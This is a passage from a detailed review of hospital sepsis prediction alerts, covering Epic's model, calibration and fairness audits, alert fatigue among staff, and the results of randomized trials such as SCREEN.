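true PPV = observed PPV + (prevented cases / flagged patients)

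true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the example, the PPV becomes 15% + 15/100 = 30%, and the sensitivity becomes 1 − 10/(25 + 15) = 75%.

Nobody can count prevented cases, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how many more patients received treatment after the launch and how much the treatment helps. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But researchers dispute how much earlier treatment helps in sepsis. The method allows only one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes. The method also assumes that clinicians respond only to alerts, not to scores they see in the chart.

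Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is, when the orders they prompt cause a patient with another illness to be recorded as having sepsis. If that happened to 15 of the flagged patients in the example, the observed PPV would return to 30%. A steady PPV after launch could mean that nothing has changed or that two errors have canceled out. The same is true of the steady sepsis rates that Wong and colleagues found after the switch to version 2.

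### Race, sex and age

Audits have found no large disadvantage for any group of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the Sepsis-3 results were:

| Group | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.4% | 0.90 |
| Men | 3.6% | 0.88 |
| Asian patients | 3.0% | 0.91 |
| Black patients | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| White patients | 3.3% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic patients | 1.7% | 0.92 |
| Non-Hispanic patients | 3.1% | 0.89 |

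Wong and colleagues compared performance by patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity at their four health systems. It rose and fell with each group's sepsis rate, with no major exceptions. At Summa Health, Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients in each department, although Black patients made up from 3% to 30% of those seen.

These results are reassuring about ranking within each group, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a shared threshold treats the groups alike. If the software halved every score in one group, that group's AUROC would not change, so this kind of audit would not detect the error. But with a threshold of 9, a patient in that group who should have scored 16 would score 8, and the software would not send an alert. Detecting this requires comparing calibration, or sensitivity at the threshold in use, across groups.

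Black patients at Mass General Brigham had a lower recorded rate of sepsis than White patients. They may have been younger or had milder complaints. Doctors may also have tested them less, the problem described earlier, in which case the audit counts some missed cases as successes. Labels based on doctors' orders cannot distinguish these explanations. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude patients who became septic before their first blood count, so if one group waits longer for blood tests, more of its cases are left out.

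Some groups also had too few sepsis cases to judge how well a score works for them. Among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race at Mass General Brigham, only 36 visits involved sepsis, and the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.85 to 0.94. MetroHealth had 30 Asian patients with sepsis.

### What a hospital can do about it

Local training is the most obviously appealing option, but the evidence for it is mixed. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model had a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity, about as good as the 14% to 20% Epic had reported from its three development sites. In the multinational intensive care study, according to Valan and colleagues, further training on a small sample from the new center improved results there, but they remained below those at the original centers. Local training also does not make scores comparable between hospitals. The four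 health systems that trained version 2 on their own patients still needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases, and Mass General Brigham's model remained poorly calibrated on its own patients.

Retraining after launch adds another risk. In the example of 1,000 patients, the 15 whom early treatment saved would enter the new training data as "not sepsis", so the model would learn to give patients like them lower scores.

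Recalibration takes less work because the hospital keeps the model and changes only how its output translates into a risk, either by shifting the model's constant term or by looking up how often local patients with each score had sepsis. The lookup would let Mass General Brigham show staff an observed frequency instead of a misleading score of 60. Most of the direct evidence comes from related fields. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of prediction after major abdominal surgery, describes one model, PERISCOPE, whose calibration and ranking of patients both improved with local adaptation, and another, GloSSI, that still performed fairly well without it. Simple recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking, and hospitals have to repeat the recalibration when the sepsis rate changes.

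A silent trial, in which the software scores live patients but staff don't see the scores or alerts, has the strongest case of the four. It tests the model on data as they arrive, including late and missing results, and it produces labels that no alert has influenced. Before any nurse had to respond to an alert, Mass General Brigham learned from its trial that the best-balanced threshold would flag a fifth of all visits. Hospitals have to run this trial before they depend on the software. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, but their hospitals were already using the alerts for patient care. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts or whether patients will do better.

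Many hospitals don't monitor their predictive models after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals did so in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Tracking the number of alerts is easy and would have caught the COVID-19 surge within days, but tracking accuracy is slow, particularly in small hospitals. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. A sensitivity of 60% measured on that many cases has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a sizable decline could go unnoticed for most of a year.

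The cleanest way to monitor a live model is to withhold its alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy in them. Ansari and colleagues point out the ethical objection that once staff rely on the alerts, those patients may be worse off without them. The strength of that objection depends on whether the alerts help patients.

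## What alerts cost in staff time and attention

Staff have to deal with every alert, whether or not it helps the patient. When most alerts are false or redundant, staff tend to ignore or dismiss them, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review mainly about drug safety, explains that staff who get many alerts start dismissing them by habit, without thinking about each one. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study looked at only one point in time, and a busy ward could produce both more alerts and more overrides.

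### False, repeated and redundant alerts

An alert can waste attention because the patient doesn't have sepsis, because the same patient set off the same alert an hour ago, or because staff are already treating the sepsis. A more accurate model mainly reduces false alerts.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State's teaching hospital, where a rule-based alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or its companion ordering tool unhelpful, 75% complained of alerts for patients without sepsis, 69% of alerts for patients already on treatment and 67% of alerts that came too often. Doctors could silence the alert for a while by recording why the patient didn't need treatment, but the screen had no explanation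 of this option, and 45% of the trainees who knew about the alert didn't know they could do this. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and annoyed ones were probably more likely to reply.

Redundant alerts are common in other hospitals too. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract, covers 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. For 22% of them, the alert came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors probably already suspected sepsis in a larger share, since they may order cultures or lactate before antibiotics.

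Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and seven people who approve, design or maintain its alerts. The clinicians rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative, and one could not recall ever catching a new case because of them. But they thought alerts for something as dangerous as sepsis should be sensitive, even if that meant false alarms. The interviews ended in March 2024, when Mass General Brigham, which includes the hospital, was just starting its silent trial of Epic's version 2, so the complaints concern an older alert.

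The interviews also help explain why hospitals keep alerts that staff dislike. One committee member said opinion leaned toward the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". A missed case can lead to a safety investigation or a citation from inspectors, while each false alert takes a few seconds of someone's time, though this happens thousands of times. The staff member who maintained the alerts thought an alert was very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

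### Minutes per case found

Wong and colleagues found that staff at the four health systems that tested version 2 would have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend 105 to 175 minutes per case found.

That estimate counts every high score as a separate alert, though, so a patient whose score stayed high for three hours would account for 12 alerts. If staff instead checked each flagged patient once, they would make four to eight checks for each case of sepsis later in the stay, which would take a modest 20 to 40 minutes. Sending an alert for every high score would take several times as much staff time per case.

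Alerts at all four systems were most frequent just after patients arrived, so much of the work falls on emergency staff.

Staff spend only seconds on most pop-ups. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large academic health system where inpatient pop-ups of all kinds appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time. That is an average of less than five seconds each, which is enough time to close a window but not to examine a patient. The total is low because staff do so little in response to the alerts.

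### Twenty-four hospitals in the first COVID-19 wave

The number of alerts can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that version 1 of Epic's model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The study aligned records from the hospitals' four health systems by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

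| | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

If each alert took five minutes to check, the average hospital's daily checking time would have risen from 3.3 hours to 5.2, when nurses had little time to spare. The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

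The researchers pointed out that even correct alerts might have led to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Pausing the alerts ended the extra work, but the study did not examine what happened to patients with sepsis during the pause.

### The 13% figure and other response rates

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), but the figure does not appear in the main text of that study. The study compares six scores for general deterioration at Yale New Haven Health and does not test the sepsis model.

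Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, reported that the sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times in the first 10 months of 2023 and that staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts (AgileMD, *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, 2024). AgileMD sells eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted. According to Sepsis Alliance (2024), a patient advocacy group, AgileMD also sponsored the webinar, and its co-founder Dana Edelson, the lead author of the cited study, moderated it.

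Yale could count its own alerts, so these concerns don't make the number wrong. But the recap does not define "acknowledged" or state whether one patient could generate many of the 140,000 alerts. It compares the 13% with eCART, where nurses completed a sepsis screen or an assessment of their own concern for more than 90% of patients with high scores. This comparison favors eCART because the 13% is a share of alerts, while the 90% is a share of patients.

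Response rates elsewhere vary widely. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert, based on the early warning score NEWS, at two Duke hospitals. It fired 175,357 times, more than 100 times in a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Other studies in the review found override rates from 49% to 96%.

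Nurses in San Diego closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without giving an answer, and clinicians assessed 89% of the patients TREWS flagged. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, according to Boussina and colleagues. This low volume probably helped, but staff training before launch and the team's choice to send alerts to nurses, who open charts often, may have helped too. The response rate held steady over the five months observed, but that may be too short for alert fatigue to develop.

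Staff can answer an alert without changing the patient's care. In *The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records*, an older study of hospitalized children, attending physicians heard about all 162 early-warning and newborn sepsis alerts, but only nine led to an intervention. Staff are even less likely to read extra material offered through an alert. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial that offered nurses a short lesson this way. The sepsis alert fired more than 30,000 times, and staff opened the lesson 30 times.

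### Does ignoring an alert harm the patient?

These studies measure how often staff ignore alerts. The claim that this harms patients is an inference, and it is harder to establish than it sounds.

If 15 of every 100 alerts are correct and staff ignore 87 of the 100 at random, they would ignore about 13 correct alerts. But staff don't choose at random, because they have information about the patient that the software doesn't, and some of those 13 alerts are for patients already on antibiotics. Ignoring alerts harms patients whose sepsis nobody has recognized and who would have been treated sooner if someone had responded. Response rates alone cannot show how many such patients there are.

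Comparing patients by how staff responded to alerts doesn't settle whether acting on them helps, either. In San Diego, septic patients whose nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than the comparison group, apparently patients whose alerts nurses closed without answering. But patients whose nurse chose "No Infection Suspected" also got antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than that group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A nurse who suspects no infection can hardly have sped up the antibiotics, so the unanswered alerts more likely involved unusual patients or chaotic shifts.

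At Duke, the NEWS alert had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. This suggests that an alert most nurses ignore does little good, but it does not show that ignoring it harmed anyone. Alert fatigue could plausibly spread, leading nurses who have learned to dismiss sepsis alerts to dismiss drug-allergy warnings too, but none of these studies measured this.

### Silencing repeats

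Many hospitals mute the software for several hours after each alert. This reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate, because the muting depends on the time since the last alert, not on whether the patient has sepsis.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 15 of whom have sepsis, and sends 10 alerts for each flagged patient. Staff get 1,000 alerts, of which 150 (15%) are correct. If the hospital keeps only the first alert for each patient, staff get 90% fewer alerts (100), but still only 15% of them are correct.

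Silencing repeat alerts can lower the share of alerts that are correct. If the septic patients' scores stayed high for longer and each patient set off 20 alerts, 300 of the original 1,150 alerts would be correct, or 26%. Keeping only each patient's first alert would lower that to 15%. Silencing can also suppress the most useful alerts, as it did in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues. Allowing another alert when the score rises sharply might help, but their simulation did not include such a rule.

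The better remedy for redundant alerts is to stop them once treatment has begun. A third of the dissatisfied Penn State trainees asked for an option to record that the patient was already being treated.

### Raising the threshold

Unlike silencing alerts, raising the threshold usually makes the remaining alerts more accurate, but the model then misses more patients. Edelson and colleagues' data on 362,926 hospital stays show this trade-off for three scores. These scores predict death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care, not sepsis specifically.

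| Score | Threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 41 | 33.5% | 82% | 11% | 31 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 54 | 10.5% | 54% | 24% | 1 hour |
| NEWS | 5 | 31.8% | 84% | 12% | 31 hours |
| NEWS | 7 | 14.2% | 67% | 22% | 8 hours |
| eCART | 94 | 20.3% | 84% | 19% | 22 hours |
| eCART | 97 | 12.9% | 76% | 27% | 11 hours |

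Raising the threshold on Epic's index removed more than two-thirds of the alerts, but it also missed about a third of the sepsis cases that the lower threshold caught and lost nearly all of the typical lead time, counting missed patients as zero. eCART lost much less, so a hospital with a better model can set a higher threshold without giving up as much. Edelson has a stake in eCART, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

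Epic also presents its sepsis model as a way to reduce alerts. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the company reports that the model flagged 27% fewer patients than scoring methods such as SIRS. Flagging fewer patients than SIRS is easy because SIRS flags so many.

### Sending alerts to a dedicated nurse or pharmacist

A hospital can have one person check every alert and pass only the worrying ones to ward staff. This can improve accuracy because it adds a clinical judgment. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits, a clinician's assessment reduced 1,210 flagged patients to 410, more than half of whom had sepsis. At five minutes each, the 1,210 checks still take about 100 hours, but ward staff receive alerts for only about a third of the flagged patients.

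The evidence is encouraging but weak. Amusa and colleagues report that Duke doubled compliance with the three-hour sepsis bundle after launching Sepsis Watch, and that its rapid-response nurses used the system readily, but they found no published figures on how often the nurses responded. They also cite a review of 18 studies in which involving pharmacists consistently shortened the time to antibiotics. In one surgical intensive care unit, an alert that paged a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse together cut that time from 4.2 hours to 1.6, but the study was small and compared patients from different periods.

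Ochsner Health combined Epic's model with nurses working remotely. In its award submission to HIMSS (2024), a health technology society, Ochsner reported that risk-adjusted sepsis mortality fell by nearly 20% between 2022 and 2023. The comparison had no control group, and finding more mild cases could have produced part of the fall.

A nurse and doctor can also meet at the bedside after each alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a study of such meetings for patients with high scores on Epic's deterioration index. The study compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be similar, so its evidence is stronger than a before-and-after comparison. The alert and meeting were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergencies and other escalations. This result applies only to patients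 near the threshold and covers deterioration from any cause, not only sepsis.

Requiring staff to give a reason for dismissing an alert has less support. The 2026 drug-safety review found only single-site studies showing that it was feasible. Hospitals can learn from the answers why staff reject alerts, as with COMPOSER, but each answer takes another click, and a hurried nurse may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

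### Screening by hand

Manual screening avoids pop-ups but takes time for every patient, including those with no sign of illness. At two minutes each, screening all 10,000 visits once would take nurses 333 hours, more than three times as long as checking the 1,210 patients the software flagged. Many hospitals that screen by hand repeat the screening every shift.

*Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviewed 17 studies. Six of the 13 that reported mortality found a statistically significant fall. But 15 of the 17 were before-and-after studies, most introduced other changes alongside screening, and the reviewers judged 11 to be at serious risk of bias. All the data predate the COVID-19 pandemic.

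Nurses ignore alerts, and they also skip manual screens. In the four studies that measured screening rates, nurses screened between 33% and 92.5% of eligible patients. Even at the hospital with the 92.5% rate, they followed the protocol and called for help after only 32.8% of positive screens.

One Brazilian hospital tried manual surveillance and then software alerts over 10 years. Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, report that the median time from triage to diagnosis was 19 hours 20 minutes at first and 12 hours 40 minutes with manual surveillance, a difference that could have been due to chance. The median fell to 2 hours 10 minutes once the software sent alerts to the hospital's telephone operators, who passed them on. Sepsis care improved in other ways over those years, so the software may not account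 for the whole drop, but the result suggests that a simple alert can work well when someone has the job of passing it on.

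## What controlled trials of sepsis alerts found

Most of the studies reporting that alerts improved care, including the Brazilian one, were not randomized, so something other than the alert may explain their results. In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets the alert, so other differences between the groups tend to even out as the trial grows.

### Randomizing patients or wards

The simplest design randomizes individual patients. The software scores all of them but sends alerts for only half. But the same nurses and doctors treat both groups, so if the alerts lead nurses to look for sepsis more carefully, the control patients benefit too and the measured difference shrinks.

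Randomizing whole wards reduces this problem. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts with silent alerts, and groups of wards then switch to live alerts at fixed intervals, in random order, until all have switched. Hospitals like the design because they can train staff ward by ward and every ward eventually gets the live alert. But most patients with silent alerts are treated earlier in the trial than most patients with live alerts, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison.

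Suppose 10 wards each treat 1,000 patients a year. Eight wards have silent alerts in the first year, and two have them in the second, when patients are sicker.

| | Deaths with silent alerts | Deaths with live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |
| Second year | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 224 of 8,000 (2.8%) |
| Both years | 270 of 10,000 (2.7%) | 264 of 10,000 (2.6%) |

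The totals are nearly equal, even though mortality was a fifth lower with live alerts in each year. Researchers can recover the difference by comparing wards within the same period. But this comparison can also mislead. It would overstate the alert's benefit if the sickest patients in the second year happened to go to the two wards that hadn't switched.

Randomization protects against bias when researchers compare everyone who was randomized, or everyone in either group who met the alert's criteria. It protects less when they compare only patients diagnosed with sepsis, because a live alert can change who gets the diagnosis.

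### Three small trials of machine-learning alerts

The first randomized trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert ran in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, from December 2016 to February 2017 and enrolled 142 patients. The hospital's existing rule-based alert monitored all of them. For 67, a model from the company Dascena also calculated a risk score every hour from vital signs, age and any available laboratory results. When the score passed 80 out of 100, the software phoned the charge nurse, who assessed the patient in the usual way.

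The average hospital stay was 10.3 days with the model and 13.0 without it. Six of the 67 patients monitored with the model died (9%), compared with 16 of the 75 monitored without it (21%). The model group also got antibiotics an average of 2.76 hours sooner.

These results are much weaker than they look. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. The p-value is about 0.08 for length of stay with an ordinary two-sided test and about 0.06 for deaths with a two-sided exact test, so neither result meets the usual 0.05 standard. The mortality difference is also implausibly large, because it implies about eight lives saved when only 31 patients in the model's group received antibiotics. Two of the researchers worked for Dascena, and the other three had grants from it.

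A larger trial was supposed to follow. *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes a plan to enroll emergency and ward patients at several centers from January 2020, but a later copy of its registry entry lists 0 participants.

MetroHealth, the Cleveland system that later helped test version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, ran a larger trial in its main emergency department in the last five months of 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the alert came from Epic's model, and the date means it was version 1. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared 313 patients who received standard care with 285 whose high scores produced a flag in the record and a message to an emergency department pharmacist.

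The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5 (p = 0.011). The two groups had similar rates of antibiotic use and fluid treatment. Neither mortality (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Pharmacist sepsis notification system improves patient outcomes*.

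This is the best randomized evidence that Epic's model can speed up care, even though the trial used the version that performed poorly in Michigan and Houston. Care may have been faster because of the pharmacist, who ordered blood tests, antibiotics and fluids after an alert, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. That could save time even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pharmacist and how much from the flag. It's also unclear how treating patients 42 minutes sooner could have given them more days out of the hospital. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, as in the New York data, and 10% of patients would otherwise die, treating them that much sooner would prevent only two or three deaths per 1,000.

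A hospital in Thailand tested a machine-learning alert in its emergency department against conventional scores such as qSOFA and MEWS, randomizing groups of patients rather than individuals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, reports results for 256 patients with sepsis in the alert group and 318 in the control group. With the alert, 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour and 94.5% within three hours, compared with 60.1% and 89.0% without it. The median time was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 without it, a difference that *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports was not significant. The alert seems to have mainly helped patients who would have waited longest. But the analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so the alert may have influenced who was included.

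### SCREEN: 60,055 ward patients in Saudi Arabia

The largest trial by far, SCREEN, used no machine learning. It tested an alert based on qSOFA, a three-item bedside check, on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the stepped-wedge design. The researchers randomized 45 medical, surgical, mixed and cancer wards into nine groups, which switched to live alerts one after another.

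The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. On wards with live alerts, a pop-up appeared in the patient's record and a message went to the charge nurse's handheld device, according to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. The nurse was to notify the doctor, who was to assess the patient for sepsis. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the hospitals expected staff to acknowledge the alert and document their response. The same software ran silently on the other wards.

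Staff received training before their ward switched to the live alert, and the program included audits and feedback. An awareness campaign covered all five hospitals from the start, so it reached the control wards too. The trial therefore tested a live alert combined with ward training and follow-up.

Critical Care Reviews gives results for 29,442 patients admitted to wards with live alerts and 30,613 admitted to wards with silent ones. The ratios below are risk ratios for deaths and vasopressor use and odds ratios for the other outcomes, all adjusted for differences between wards and changes over time.

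| Outcome | Live alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressors | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |
| Rapid-response call | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Intensive care admission | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
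| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| Code blue (emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

Adjusted mortality was 15% lower with live alerts, or one fewer death for every 206 patients screened. That comes to about 143 deaths avoided on live-alert wards. The median hospital stay was also slightly shorter, at 3.7 days compared with 3.9.

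The raw death rates were nearly identical, so the whole estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. More than half of COMPOSER's estimated benefit also came from statistical modeling, but SCREEN has the advantage of randomized wards, with both kinds of alert running at the same time. There is also good reason to expect the raw comparison to hide a benefit. COVID-19 arrived during the trial, and 11.8% of the live-alert patients had it on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The live-alert patients were also more likely to have weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%).

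But the pandemic also makes the adjustment harder to get right. Hospitals converted some wards to intensive care units, so the researchers excluded the data from those periods, and they had to lengthen two of the trial periods. Comparing wards within each period would remove most of the distortion if COVID-19 affected them all in much the same way, but some could remain if it hit certain wards much harder than others.

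### What staff did after a SCREEN alert

Alerts, live or silent, fired for 4,299 patients (14.6%) in the live group and 5,394 (17.6%) in the silent group. Among alerted patients in the live group, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% and doctors for 72%. The silent group's figures were 12% and 13% instead of zero because some patients had moved to wards with live alerts. This mixing probably made the measured effect smaller.

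| Care of alerted patients | Live alerts | Silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotic during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Fluid treatment more than doubled, but most flagged patients in both groups got neither fluids nor a lactate test within 12 hours. If the alerts caused the difference in fluids, they led to about 330 more patients receiving fluids early. Fluids alone could explain 143 fewer deaths only if they saved more than two in five of those patients. Extra antibiotics, closer observation and earlier attention to problems other than sepsis could all have contributed, but the change in recorded care still looks small compared with the estimated change in mortality.

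The worse outcomes deserve as much weight as the mortality result because they come from the same trial and similar adjustments. Taken at face value, the ratios correspond to about 200 more patients starting kidney replacement therapy and about 40 more with *C. difficile* infections. Critics of faster treatment had predicted more *C. difficile*. The increase in kidney replacement therapy could be a harm, or it could be partly due to patients surviving long enough to need it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the rise in code blue calls may not mean there were more cardiac arrests.

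The researchers also counted as alive any patient who left the hospital before day 90, so SCREEN cannot show whether deaths after discharge changed. That matters because, in the study of SEP-1, more discharges to hospice offset the fall in hospital deaths.

### Trials that found no benefit

A trial at Stanford, published in 2019, randomized 1,123 ward patients whose records showed suspected infection, organ dysfunction and at least three SIRS signs. For 595 of them, the software paged a "crisis nurse", who helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. For medical patients in this group, it also paged the treating team. Staff had instructions to go to the bedside and decide whether the patient had severe sepsis. The software paged no one for the other 528.

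Within three hours, 35.0% of patients with a live alert and 36.7% of those with a silent one had a new antibiotic order. In-hospital mortality at 30 days was 6.2% with live alerts and 6.8% with silent ones. Chart review found that 61% of alerts were correct, which is very high for a sepsis alert. But many of the correct alerts were redundant, because about two-thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired.

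The trial was also too small. The researchers had planned for 3,000 hospital stays, but the hospital's quality committee stopped the randomization early so that everyone could have the alert. The mortality figures are compatible with anything from about 40% fewer deaths to 40% more, and SCREEN's result falls well within that range. The lactate testing rate was 14.1% with live alerts and 10.8% with silent ones, almost the same gap as in SCREEN. The gap was not statistically significant at Stanford, but SCREEN had more than eight times as many alerted patients, which made its rise in testing much harder to attribute to chance.

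*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning alerts in a stepped-wedge trial at four pediatric emergency departments in Colorado. The models predicted septic shock from data available at arrival and two hours later. The analysis covered the 1,331 visits, out of about 200,000, that involved a concern for sepsis. Within an hour of suspicion, 39.0% of children with the alert and 38.9% without it received both antibiotics and a rapid infusion of fluid. The odds of shock did not differ clearly either (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.46).

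The main outcome measured time from when staff suspected sepsis, so it could have missed the benefit of suspecting it sooner. If an alert made a doctor suspect sepsis an hour earlier and treatment followed at the usual pace, the result would not change. The shock outcome would capture that benefit, but its interval is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), the investigators Bajaj and Scott point to the quality of existing care in the four departments, which had worked on sepsis for 10 years and had strong triage. Clinicians still liked the tool and kept using it after the trial, describing it as an unobtrusive safety net against a catastrophic miss. Such misses are rare, so even a tool that prevented some might not change the average result.

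Giving clinicians better instructions after an alert may not be enough to speed treatment. *An Electronic Tool for the Evaluation and Treatment of Sepsis* (2015) randomized 407 intensive care patients at a hospital that already had sepsis alerts. For half of them, clinicians had an electronic tool to guide assessment and treatment. Clinicians rarely used the tool, and treatment was no faster.

### Pooling the trials

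*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomized trials with 3,409 septic patients. The pooled odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients with alerts received them only five minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. If alerts do lower mortality in these trials, faster antibiotics are unlikely to be the main reason.

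Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend screening and that guidelines should be reconsidered. Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. SCREEN's estimate of a 15% reduction is almost the same as theirs and much more precise. Weighted by precision, SCREEN would make up more than 90% of a combined estimate, so an updated analysis could become statistically significant while depending almost entirely on one trial's adjustments. It would also mix results from septic patients with results from all ward patients.

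Reviews that include non-randomized studies report larger or more certain benefits. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined six randomized trials with 30 other studies and estimated a 29% reduction. Its Bayesian method started with an estimate from the non-randomized studies and updated it with the trials. Because there were so few trials, the result depends heavily on the weaker, non-randomized studies.

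The same review estimated a 44% reduction for machine-learning alerts and 27% for rule-based ones. The difference is poor evidence that machine learning saves more lives, because the two kinds of alert were tested in different hospitals with different patients, and the intervals around the estimates overlap.

### Why some trials were positive

| Trial | Type of alert | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
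| San Francisco, intensive care | Machine learning | Charge nurse | Shorter stays and fewer deaths, on one-sided tests |
| MetroHealth, emergency | Machine learning | Treating staff and pharmacist | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
| Thailand, emergency | Machine learning | Emergency staff | More antibiotics within one and three hours |
| SCREEN, wards | qSOFA rule | Nurses and doctors | Lower adjusted mortality, some worse outcomes |
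| Stanford, wards | SIRS-based rule | Crisis nurse and medical teams | No clear difference |
| Colorado, children's emergency | Machine learning | Treating staff | No clear difference |

The positive trials did not differ consistently from the others in the type of alert they used. SCREEN's positive result came from a simple rule, while a machine-learning model made no clear difference in the Colorado trial. The San Francisco and Thai trials come closest to testing what machine learning adds, because their control patients had simpler alerts or scores, but both trials were small.

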